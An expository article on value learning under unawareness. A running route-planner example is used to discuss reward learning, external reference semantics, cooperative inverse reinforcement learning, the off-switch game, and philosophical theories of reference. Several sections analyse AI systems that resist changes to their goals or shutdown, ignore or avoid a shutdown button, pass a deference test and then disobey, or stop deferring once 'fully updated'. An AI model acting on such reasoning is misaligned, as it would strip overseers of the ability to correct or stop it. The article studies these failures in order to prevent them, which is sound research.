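# Value learning under unawareness

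## What it means to be unaware of a feature

Value learning is an approach to building artificial agents in which the system works out what people want and acts on that, instead of following a goal that a programmer has fully specified. Most of the technical work is called reward learning. The learner uses people's choices, corrections, demonstrations or statements to infer a number for each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes they like better. It can only take into account the aspects of an outcome that it can represent, and people care about far more than designers think to list. A learner is unaware of a feature when its model contains nothing that stands for that feature, so it assigns no probability to any claim about it. Economists, logicians and philosophers call this unawareness, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. A learner that has no variable for noise, for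 example, is in a different position from one that has the variable but doesn't know how much somebody minds noise.

### A linear reward and two routes

A feature is a measurable aspect of an outcome on which its value may depend, such as travel time or noise. A widely used reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

value = weight₁ · feature₁ + weight₂ · feature₂ + … + weightₖ · featureₖ

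In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which deals with robots that learn from human input, the reward is a weighted sum of each feature's total along the robot's whole path. The robot has to learn the weights, but it is assumed to have the list of features before the questions begin. That list may come from an engineer, from earlier learning or from a language model that has read a description of the task. Rubric-based training of language models uses much the same arithmetic. A rubric is a checklist with a weight on each item, and a judge marks every item 0 or 1. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the reward is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the total of the positive weights, with any result below 0 set to 0 and any result above 1 set to 1.

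Now take a planner that picks routes for one user. It scores a route by minutes and fuel. The user also minds noise, and the true value of a route to her is

−minutes − 2 · fuel − 4 · noise

but the planner has no variable for noise. Two routes are on offer.

| Route | Minutes | Fuel | Noise | Score on minutes and fuel | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 4 | −26 | −42 |
| B | 25 | 4 | 1 | −33 | −37 |

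Even with the right weights on minutes and fuel, the planner scores A 7 points higher than B, although B is actually better by 5.

Real route planners have a similar structure. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns rewards from Google Maps users' trips over a road network of 200 million states. It lists predicted duration, distance, surface condition, speed limit, name changes and road type as road features, but not noise. One of its models is linear. Another adds a free parameter for every road segment, and in one case it learned a large positive reward on a gated segment, which corrected an error in the data. Such a parameter could capture some of the effect of noise on a road that people already drive, but it would give the planner no information about a loud road that nobody has driven yet.

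### Why no prior leads to route B

Suppose the planner does not know the weights. Its hypothesis space is the set of answers it can represent and assign probability to, which here is every pair of weights that penalises both minutes and fuel. Its prior is the probability it assigns to each answer before seeing any evidence. Bayesian updating multiplies each answer's probability by the probability of the observed behaviour under that answer, then rescales the results to sum to one.

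To do this, the planner needs a model of how people choose. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use a common one in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. It assumes people are noisily optimal, meaning that they tend to pick what suits them, and a worse option becomes exponentially less likely as its shortfall grows. In the simplest version with two routes, if route A scores *d* points higher than route B under some hypothesis, the user takes B with probability 1/(1 + *e*^*d*).

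The planner starts with three equally likely hypotheses: the user cares only about minutes, about minutes and fuel equally, or only about fuel. In each, the weights on minutes and fuel add up to one. A scores 5, 3 and 1 points higher than B under these hypotheses, respectively. The user, who dislikes noise, takes B. The hypotheses gave that choice probabilities of 0.7, 4.7 and 26.9 per cent, so the update changes their own probabilities to about 2, 15 and 83 per cent. Although B burns more fuel, the planner is now highly confident that the user cares only about fuel, because A's lead over B is smallest under that hypothesis.

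The planner still recommends A. Let *m* and *f* be the sizes of the costs per minute and per unit of fuel. A's lead over B is then 5*m* + *f*, which is positive unless both are zero, so A's expected lead under a uniform prior over the weights is positive too. Updating only shifts probability among hypotheses under which A ranks first, so the recommendation stays the same even if the user takes B every morning for a year.

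A designer could let the weights take either sign. The planner could then explain her behaviour by inferring that she enjoys driving. It would recommend B for the wrong reason, and on another day it would send her on a longer route along a loud road.

Missing a feature does not always lead to the wrong choice. The two routes differ by 3 units of noise, so noise overturns A's 7-point lead only if its weight is above 7/3. At a weight of 2, the planner would have been right to choose A. A missing feature can even favour the option already chosen. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904 when imported coal seemed to some a viable alternative. The decision-makers arguably chose correctly, even though they were unaware of coal's effect on the climate, one of the best reasons to choose hydropower.

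### Knowing, being unsure, being unaware

If the planner has a noise variable with the right weights, it computes −42 for A and −37 for B and picks B. If it has the variable but doesn't know the weight, it is in ordinary uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several represented possibilities is true. If it considers weights of 0 and 4 equally likely, the average is 2, so noise counts for only 6 points in B's favour and the planner picks A. That is a mistake, but its possible source, the uncertain weight, is already in the planner's model, and one answer to the question "how much do you mind noise?" would correct it.

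Training data often leave the value of a known feature undetermined. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call such features underspecified. This can happen because the person giving demonstrations has too much to attend to and neglects some aspect of the task, or because the training situations never bring that aspect out. If all the user's recorded trips had been on equally noisy roads, for example, they would not show how much noise matters to her. Merker and colleagues' robot identifies the features that the demonstrations covered too thinly, names them in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations aimed at them. It can make these requests only for features it can name. In a simulated tabletop task and a user study with a real robot arm, the requests recovered the person's reward significantly better than random ones did.

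The planner in the running example has no variable for noise. It behaves just like a planner that is certain noise has weight zero, and the difference shows only when somebody tries to repair it. The mistakenly certain planner needs only a new weight, while the unaware planner needs a variable for noise, a way of measuring it on each road, and starting probabilities for its weight. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot arm carrying a cup. A person keeps pushing the arm down so that the cup stays near the table, but the robot has no variable for distance to the table. They argue that methods that track uncertainty over objectives fail here because those methods compare hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct.

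Their term for this is misspecification, which means that the hypothesis space does not contain the truth. Misspecification is broader than unawareness. For example, if the user did not mind the first twenty minutes of a drive but hated every minute after that, a linear model would be misspecified even though no feature is missing.

The last state is awareness of unawareness, in which the planner's model has the same two variables as before and an entry for whatever they leave out. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) gives the example of somebody deciding whether to have a child, who recognises that some aspect of the experience matters to her decision but cannot say what it is. She does not know what the possible outcomes are, let alone which will occur. Suspecting a missing feature does not by itself favour B, since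 the feature might equally count against B. But it gives the planner grounds to treat −26 and −33 as provisional, and perhaps to ask the user an open question.

A designer can be in this state when the learner is not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that listing the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it can be misleading, bloated or subtly false. In the rubrics it examines, most of the weight is on things that should be present. Training greatly improved scores on those items, but scores on what should be absent stayed flat or fell. Whoever writes such a rubric may know that it is incomplete, but the reward formula has no term for that knowledge.

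A planner may be able to name a feature but not measure it. Suppose the designer adds noise with its correct weight of 4 but has no readings for either road. If the planner can assign probabilities to the noise levels, this is ordinary uncertainty. If those probabilities are the same for both roads, the noise terms cancel and A still wins by 7, but the planner can calculate what a noise survey would be worth. If the planner has only the word "noise", with no probabilities and no link to any road, the word cannot affect either road's score. *Beyond Uncertainty* gives a usable test, under which an agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A planner with only the word fails this test, so it is unaware of noise, though it is aware that something called "noise" is missing. The reason for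 the gap doesn't affect the result, so a momentary lapse counts as unawareness, as does lacking the concept. Steele and Stefánsson admit that the line between those two is not sharp.

### Missing features and other missing things

Decision theory describes a choice by listing actions, states of the world that the agent does not control, and the consequence of each action in each state. The planner's lists might omit a third route (an action), the chance of a flood (a state), or the outcome in which the car is stranded overnight (a consequence). Its scoring formula could still be complete despite any of these gaps. A missing feature is a fault in the formula itself, and it can cause the planner to rank options wrongly even when they were already listed.

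Much of the theory concerns the other gaps. The main example in *Beyond Uncertainty* is a conservationist who wants only to get rid of pests and weeds and is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She overlooks both the option of chemical control and the possibility that the moth will eat native plants. *Beyond Uncertainty* takes an agent's ends as given. Early machine-learning work also began with gaps in the description of the world. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) criticized standard methods for requiring every possible state and action in advance, and presented an agent that discovers missing ones through an expert's messages and trial and error. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) comes closer to the planner's problem because its agent starts out unaware of factors critical to its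 success.

A value learner's account of someone else's ends can also be incomplete either because the learner lacks a variable or because the person is unclear about their own ends. The running example is the first case, since the user knows that she minds noise and only the planner lacks the variable. For the second, London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and see no options except dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they discover that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Earlier formal work on uncertain values, London and Mohseni note, looked for the relative weights of fixed values, which is also what a linear reward learner does. The arborist and baker instead have to draw a distinction they had not drawn before. Similarly, if the user had never noticed that noise was what bothered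 her about route A, she would not mention it when asked to list what she cares about.

### Refinement and expansion

Philosophers call the addition of possibilities to a model awareness growth. It can happen by refinement, which splits an old possibility into finer ones, or by expansion, which adds a possibility outside all the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson treat recognising an entirely new variable as refinement, and recognising a further value of a known variable as expansion. In their example, a prospective parent refines her model if she realises that the child's sociability will matter to her, and expands it if she learns of a kind of tiredness she had not known existed.

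By this definition, discovering noise is a refinement. Before the discovery, the planner had one outcome, "20 minutes, 3 units of fuel", with a score of −26. Afterwards it has several outcomes for the same trip, including one at noise 1 worth −30 and one at noise 4 worth −42. This refinement reverses the planner's choice without adding a route. If the planner's travel times stopped at two hours, discovering that a car could be stranded until morning would be an expansion.

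Becoming aware of a new possibility differs from ordinary learning. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, describes a patient who gives three diseases probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. His doctor then tells him that the third disease has two variants and that his tests rule out one of them. The patient never had a probability for the event he has just learned, so he cannot use Bayes' rule to update on it. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. One candidate, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the probability ratios among the old possibilities unchanged.

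Some philosophers doubt that expansion is a separate category from refinement. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart, and that orthodox Bayesianism can handle it. Steele and Stefánsson keep both terms, but even they represent an expansion that the agent anticipates as splitting a catch-all, a placeholder for "none of the above". London and Mohseni treat new actions the same way. This disagreement matters less for missing features than for missing outcomes, because a new variable is a refinement on either view.

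A designer who wants the planner to end up on route B has several tasks, roughly in this order. The designer first has to define the goal by what the user cares about, regardless of which features the planner currently lists. The model then needs a way to represent that the list is incomplete, and a hypothesis space that can grow. Next, the designer has to estimate how likely and how valuable a discovery would be, and decide how the planner should act in the meantime. The planner then has to detect that a feature is missing, find it or be taught it, and revise its old beliefs and values to fit. Finally, the designer has to test whether the whole arrangement works.

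## Treating the goal as something outside its current description

A route planner whose goal is to minimise minutes and fuel has no reason to let anyone add a term for noise to its formula. Suppose its designer offers to add one, and the planner can foresee that it would then send the user by route B, which scores −33 on minutes and fuel, instead of route A, which scores −26. By the planner's current formula, the change lowers the score by 7 points. That calculation is correct, but the planner is treating the formula as its goal, when the designer meant it as a first attempt at describing what the user wants.

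In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for benevolent AI systems, Yudkowsky (2001) ran a similar calculation for a system with three goals whose programmers want to delete one. The system predicts that allowing the deletion would lead to a future that fulfils only two of its three present goals, while refusing would lead to one that fulfils all three, so it refuses. His remedy is external reference semantics, under which the system treats the content of its goal as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, and these hypotheses may be wrong or incomplete. According to *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki entry on the book, this is needed once a system can resist changes to its goals. The designer of an ordinary navigation app can simply edit it because the app can't resist.

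### Three ways to read a goal

Yudkowsky calls the goal "Friendliness" and asks what exactly a system is trying to achieve when it pursues it. It might be whatever its concept of Friendliness happens to contain. It might be a fixed description, such as a list that includes fulfilling requests. Or it might be an external referent that the description approximates, where a referent is the thing in the world that a concept or goal is about. For the planner, the three readings come out like this:

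| What the planner is trying to achieve | If it overwrites its formula with "every route scores 1,000" | If the designer adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| A high score on whatever formula it has stored under "good route" | Complete success | Worth allowing only if scores go up |
| A high value of −minutes − 2 · fuel | No gain | A loss of 7 points |
| What the user wants from a route, which −minutes − 2 · fuel approximates | No gain | Probably an improvement |

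A planner that pursues whatever formula it has stored can succeed by rewriting that formula. Yudkowsky calls this a wireheading error, in which the indicator of success replaces success itself. Committing the planner to its present formula prevents this, because rewriting the formula does not satisfy the present one. For the same reason, the planner will resist its own designer's attempts to change the formula, and Yudkowsky calls such a system "too stable". To avoid both failures, a planner must aim at the thing outside the formula that the formula is meant to describe.

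Such a planner treats what people tell it as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, a system is 90 per cent sure that some action X is Friendly. Its programmers say so 80 per cent of the time when X is Friendly and object 90 per cent of the time when it isn't. They seldom make mistakes and otherwise say nothing. By Bayes' rule, hearing "X is Friendly" raises the system's confidence to 99.86 per cent, and hearing the opposite makes it 99.9 per cent sure that X is unfriendly. Silence raises its confidence in X to 95.24 per cent, because these programmers are more likely to object to an unfriendly action than to approve a Friendly one. This could mislead a learner with a missing feature, since a planner with these numbers would take a user's silence about noise as mild approval of route A.

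### Wanting to learn what one cannot name

Suppose a possible future has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the current description of the goal, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Yudkowsky multiplies the two and concludes that the future has an 81 per cent chance of meeting the external referent. The product leaves out futures that serve the referent even though the description is wrong. If *q* is the chance that this future serves the referent given a wrong description, and the two 90 per cent chances are independent, the full figure is

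0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × *q* = 0.81 + 0.1*q*

which lies anywhere between 81 and 91 per cent. Route A would be such a case if the user's weight on noise were 2, since the planner's formula would be wrong and A would still be the better route.

The omission can change a decision. If one option has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the description and another has an 85 per cent chance, the products are 81 and 76.5 per cent, but the second option is better if its *q* is more than 0.45 higher. A learner that is unaware of what the description lacks has no obvious way to set *q* for either option. Yudkowsky thought a single probability for a whole description was too crude. He wanted a separate degree of confidence for each conclusion, along with "vast stretches of known unknowns".

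He argues that for most choices, doubt about the description cancels out because it applies about equally to every option. It does not cancel out when an action affects what the system can later learn. Cutting itself off from its programmers makes a future version of the system less likely to know about the missing 10 per cent, and so less likely to achieve it. The system can conclude this without knowing anything specific about what is missing.

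Yudkowsky gives two ways for the system to conclude that it should ask the programmers what Friendliness is. It can branch on each listed possibility. If Friendliness is X, asking gives the system a 90 per cent chance of choosing X, against 50 per cent if it doesn't ask, and the same goes for Y. Alternatively, it can abstract from the details and reason that asking is a good way to find out, because the method works about equally well whatever the answer is. He notes that branching is more cumbersome but takes less intelligence, since abstraction requires the system to generalise from experience.

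Branching fails under unawareness. Route A comes first under every hypothesis the planner has, so the planner will recommend A whatever the user answers. By this method, a question about her preferences has no value, and the planner should never ask one if answering takes her even a second. Abstraction gives the planner a reason to ask anyway, provided it has some evidence that open questions tend to improve route formulas. This argument depends on the assumption that asking works regardless of what is missing. It holds up well for noise, which the user knows she minds, and less well for something she has not yet noticed about herself.

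Attaching adjustable numbers to a list of goals is not enough to produce this behaviour. A system that assigns "probabilities" to its goals, and changes them when certain events happen, is formally the same as one with goals whose strengths those events raise or lower. Yudkowsky warns that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one". Those events would probably become the real goal. For example, a planner that raises its score for a route whenever the user taps a thumbs-up has an incentive to obtain taps by any means. If the planner treats a tap only as evidence of what she wants, it learns nothing from a tap it has faked. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the programmers sometimes approve of an unfriendly action, so the model treats their approval as separate from the friendliness it is meant to indicate.

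### A robot that knows what it does not know

Fifteen years later, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised a comparable separation as a game. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.) A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot starts with a prior over θ, known to both players, and updates it as it watches her act. Because the robot receives her actual reward rather than its own estimate of it, both benefit when she teaches it about θ.

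The game begins with a random draw of θ from the prior, so the robot's hypothesis space contains the true value by construction. In one example, the human and the robot make office supplies, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the human's preference for paperclips over staples. The robot can learn that preference as precisely as her behaviour allows. If she also disliked the machine's noise, no value of θ would express that dislike.

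In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) then asked whether a robot of this kind would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's verdict, or switch itself off. Suppose the planner is in a self-driving car that is about to take route A, and that if the car is off, the user drives herself by route B, an outcome we count as 0. Route A is then worth 7 − 3*w* to her, where *w* is her weight on noise. If the planner has a noise variable and assigns equal probability to weights of 0 and 4, A is worth either 7 or −5, so setting off at once is worth 1 on average. If the planner waits, she accepts A when it is worth 7 and stops the car when it is worth −5, so waiting is worth 3.5 on average, 2.5 more than setting off at once.

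In general, when the person decides rationally and *U* is the value of the action to her, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best option is

min( E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) )

In the example, the two terms are 3.5 and 2.5. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

A planner with no noise variable doesn't think that. Under every pair of weights it can represent, A beats B, so the second term is zero and waiting gains it nothing, however unsure it is about minutes and fuel. If it also allows that she might stop the car by mistake, it expects waiting to make things worse. With a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken stop, an action that looks worth 7 is worth only 6.3 after waiting, so the planner expects to do better by driving off without asking. *The AI off-switch problem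 as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that with a boundedly rational human, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The planner shows that this condition isn't sufficient, because its uncertainty is only about weights that never change which action it prefers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of human irrationality, but no distribution over positive values of *U* makes waiting strictly better.

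A designer also can't fix this by making the robot less certain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that of the correct Bayesian belief. Any more uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful. In their main results, they assume that the human's utility is drawn from the same distribution that the robot holds as its belief, and they leave the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

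### When the prior leaves the truth out

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when that assumption fails. In its game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human does better not to play.

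A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. The robot is uncertain about θ and has the correct prior over it, but the theorems about deference still fail because the robot calculates that shutdown has the lowest value whether θ is 0 or 1.

Carey tried several patches. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can play safe and get 0.9 on average, but a robot that finds a way to avoid the states where the button works is as dangerous as before. A large reward for shutting down makes even a robot that is working correctly switch itself off. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

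The planner without a noise variable is stuck in much the same way as in the sign-error case, but another of Carey's cases is closer to a missing feature. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot obey its human for a trial period, check how well its model predicts her orders, and defer to her permanently if it predicts them badly. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and treats them as the same action. The human always orders the better one, so the robot predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and from then on performs the worse one. If the better action were shutting down, the robot could ignore that instruction permanently. A planner would fail in the same way if its map merged a quiet lane and a loud bypass that took the same time and fuel. It would predict the user's choice of road perfectly and then drive her down the bypass every morning.

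Carey concludes that uncertainty alone would keep a system correctable only if the system were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when the reward, the prior and the system's way of sorting actions are all wrong. Such a module would protect the user from the planner's mistakes, but it wouldn't teach the planner about noise.

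A system that starts with the right variables may also lose them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes agents that modify their own hypothesis spaces and prune dimensions that seem redundant for reward, including some they would need to represent concepts such as consent or harm. The agents then treat corrections about a pruned concept as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as part of a theoretical taxonomy and does not claim to have validated it on deployed systems.

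### Fully updated deference

Even a learner that starts out willing to defer may stop. *updated deference* considers an AI that has several candidate utility functions and believes that people know which is correct. When they walk towards its off switch, it infers that the one it currently favours is wrong and lets them press the switch. But the AI may do better by studying people until it knows the right utility function and then optimising that function itself. Once it has "fully updated", it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees reaching that point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned of a similar problem. In their off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, but with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

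Whether this is a problem depends on the planner's hypothesis space. If the planner has learned the correct weight on noise, the user loses little when it stops asking. If its hypotheses include no noise variable, it becomes practically certain that she cares only about fuel and keeps recommending A. It has then learned all that its hypotheses allow, so it stops deferring to her even though it is still wrong. The essay accepts that if designers could specify a prior that reliably led to people's true values, they could let the AI update at any speed. It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a prior.

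Keeping the learner permanently uncertain would not by itself make it defer to people. If people's behaviour carried no information about the target, the AI would have no reason to think them good at pursuing it, so no reason to defer to them. If no observation can settle some of its doubt, the AI averages over that doubt and behaves as though it had one fixed utility function. Such doubt can persist even when the truth is in the hypothesis space. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if every action that is best under the true goal is also best under a rival goal, an observer who assumes that the person simply acts on her goal can never become certain which one she has.

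An AI that would resist a change to its utility function would, by default, also resist a change to the prior and the updating rule that produce it. External reference semantics has the same problem. Yudkowsky's system accepts new descriptions of Friendliness because it treats its programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness, and he admits that it got this idea from the programmers. He thinks this circularity is harmless as long as the programmers are reliable, and he sees no way to program absolute trust into a system that has independent grounds for doubt.

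According to the essay, it seems necessary for an AI to expect its own conclusions about the target to be wrong, even after it has taken all the evidence into account, and to expect people to do better. An explicit entry for "something is missing", like those in formal models of unawareness, looks like a candidate. But it would have to answer the essay's objection that an AI with any explicit structure of doubt will simply update on that as well.

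### What makes the goal about one thing and not another

All of this assumes that the description of the goal refers to something. Yudkowsky's provisional answer is that programmers know what Friendliness is and tell the system. He notes that the system will eventually look for the source of the programmers' knowledge.

The philosophers Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (lectures given in 1970), and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), gave the best-known account of how a word can refer to something nobody can yet describe. People apply a word to samples, such as the liquid in a nearby lake, and mean it to cover anything of the same kind. The liquid's underlying structure determines what counts as the same kind, whether or not anybody has discovered it. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water has a different chemical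 composition, which he calls XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, and speakers on both would have described their liquids the same way. He argues that "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

If goals can work like this, a planner with no variable for noise could already be aiming at something that includes noise, much as a speaker in 1750 who said "water" was referring to H₂O without having a concept of hydrogen. The planner's formula would then only partly describe its target, and the designer who repaired the formula would be discovering something about that target.

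Something other than description must fix what at least some terms refer to. Chalmers explains why in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. If every non-logical term got its referent from descriptions made of other such terms, almost any world with enough objects in it would make the whole theory true. Philosophers have proposed that causal links help fix reference, and also naturalness, the idea that words tend to refer to the more fundamental of the available candidates. "Gold", for instance, refers to the element and not to the element plus fool's gold. But Chalmers observes that speakers who know the facts about gold reach that verdict themselves, and he argues that causation and naturalness affect reference mostly through what speakers are disposed to judge. If he is right, "water" referred to a hidden structure because speakers were disposed to judge what counts as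 water by its hidden structure, and it is an open question whether people use "good" in the same way.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask why a neural network's output of "550" should mean that a loan applicant is a poor credit risk, when the same network, trained on other data, could have predicted political affiliation. They look for the answer outside the program, partly in its causal history. The planner's causal history leaves several candidates for what its goal refers to. The user's preferences caused the trips in its training data, but so did closed roads, habit and the suggestions of her old navigation app. The nearest cause of each record was her tap on the screen. If the nearest cause fixed the referent, the planner would be aiming at taps, which is close to the failure that external reference was supposed to prevent.

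### From water to value

Richard Boyd extended the causal account to morality in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anybody thinks. For Boyd, a term refers to a property when causal links between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of the property. He suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and autonomy, together with whatever makes them support one another. People pursued health long before they knew of vitamins, and learning about vitamins taught them more about what they had been pursuing. Similarly, a feature of value missing from the current description could already be part of the goal and open to investigation.

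Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in a series of papers from the early 1990s with a thought experiment they called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do, to evaluate actions and decide what to do. But different properties causally regulate the use of these words on each planet, roughly those of a consequentialist theory on Earth and those of a duty-based theory on Moral Twin Earth. On the causal account, the two populations are talking about different things, as they are with "water". When chemists from the two planets discover the difference between H₂O and XYZ, they have nothing left to argue about. Horgan and Timmons think that visitors who discovered the moral difference would see a real disagreement about what is right. If so, causal regulation cannot give moral words their meaning.

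A defender of Boyd can answer that people may disagree about what to do even when they mean different things by "right", so the two planets can still disagree. But this answer leaves a problem for value learning. A learner trained on one planet would have a determinate referent for "right", but discovering that this referent includes some feature would give the other planet's inhabitants no reason to care about that feature.

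The objection has less force against the route planner. If one user's "good route" depends on noise and another's depends on scenery, they don't contradict each other, since each means a route that suits her. A learner that serves one person can take its goal to refer to what that person cares about, without assuming moral realism. A goal like Friendliness can't avoid the objection this way because it is meant to cover everybody.

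Even for one person, there may be no fact that fixes the referent. "Undiscovered structure" can then still mean a pattern in how she would judge if she knew more. Yudkowsky gives an example of the minimum such a pattern requires. Programmers tell a traffic-control system, one vehicle at a time, that each should travel at 40 miles per hour, and then a new vehicle appears. The system can predict the new vehicle's proper speed if it assumes that the target is coherent, or that the programmers have a general rule in mind. If the right speed for each vehicle were an unrelated fact, even thousands of known cases would not help predict the next. The route user's judgements could have this sort of pattern whether or not any further fact explains them, and the designer can look for it by showing her the noise readings and asking her again. If she changes to B and stays with B however she gets the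 information, there is a legitimate sense in which noise was there to be discovered.

Her answer might instead depend on the order in which she learns things. If she hears about the noise first, she settles on B, but if she first hears that route A runs along the sea, she settles on A and stops minding the noise. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) defines the target as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, so far as those wishes agree. Her wishes don't agree, because they depend on the order, so this account doesn't determine which route she really wanted. The planner could still estimate how likely she is to choose each route, but the estimate would depend on what it chose to tell her first.

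## Stating in a formal model that something is missing

A planner that treats its formula as provisional needs a way to represent that the formula leaves something out. Economists and logicians had trouble even with the simpler task of describing, from the outside, an agent that is unaware of something, because their usual model of knowledge cannot represent such an agent.

### Knowledge as a set of states

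A state is a complete description of how things might be, and Ω is the set of all states. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which route A is loud. In each state ω the agent considers some set of states possible, P(ω), and it knows an event if the event holds throughout that set:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E) is an event, so K can apply to it. With ¬ for "not", K(¬K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that it doesn't know E.

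Ordinary uncertainty can be modelled with two states, one where A is loud and one where A is quiet, and a planner that can't tell which is actual. In both states, the planner doesn't know that A is loud, so ¬K(loud) is the whole of Ω, and the planner knows that it doesn't know. Whenever the sets P(ω) divide Ω into separate cells, an agent either knows an event E or knows that it doesn't know E, which is wrong for an agent that has never considered E.

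An obvious repair is to drop the requirement of separate cells. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) tests this idea on Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. In state *a* a human intruder makes the dog bark, in state *b* an intruding dog makes the cat howl, and in state *c* nobody comes and there is silence. Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence, so in *c* he still considers all three states possible. There he doesn't know {*a*}, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he would know that only in *b*. He therefore seems unaware of the human intruder. But if unawareness means having no knowledge of an event at any level, however many times one repeats "doesn't know that he doesn't know", then the event "Watson is unaware of {*a*}" is {*c*}. Watson is never unaware of {*c*}, so he is aware of his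 own unawareness of {*a*}.

### The impossibility proof

Let U(E) be the event that the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues do not define U. They only require it to satisfy three axioms:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. The agent never knows, of a specific event, that it is unaware of that event.
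- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

They add necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. The proof then takes four steps.

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. Plausibility, applied to the event U(E), gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω. Steps 1 and 2 therefore give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
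4. By necessitation K(Ω) is Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty, and U(E) is empty too.

Since E could be any event, the agent is never unaware of anything. Suppose the planner were unaware of the possibility that A is loud. The statement "the planner does not know that it is unaware of this possibility" would be true in every state, so by necessitation the planner would know it. But plausibility and AU introspection imply that the planner can't know it.

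The first three steps don't use necessitation, so we can replace it with monotonicity, the rule that if E ⊆ F then K(E) ⊆ K(F). Every event F is a subset of Ω, so K(F) ⊆ K(Ω), and therefore ¬K(Ω) ⊆ ¬K(F). Combined with step 3, this gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F) for every F. An agent that is unaware of even one event therefore knows nothing, so a planner unaware of noise would not know that A takes 20 minutes. Any K built from a P(ω) obeys both necessitation and monotonicity, so no other choice of P would have fixed the Watson model.

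Dekel and colleagues give a three-state example that breaks both rules and satisfies the three axioms while still allowing some unawareness. They reject it because an agent that is aware of E should at least know that E implies E. In a standard model, "E implies E" is Ω, so being aware of any event requires knowing Ω. By step 3, an agent that is unaware of one event doesn't know Ω, so it would be unaware of every event.

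They trace the problem to two assumptions of the standard model: that every state makes every proposition either true or false, and that whether an agent knows or is aware of a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true.

### Awareness sets and lattices

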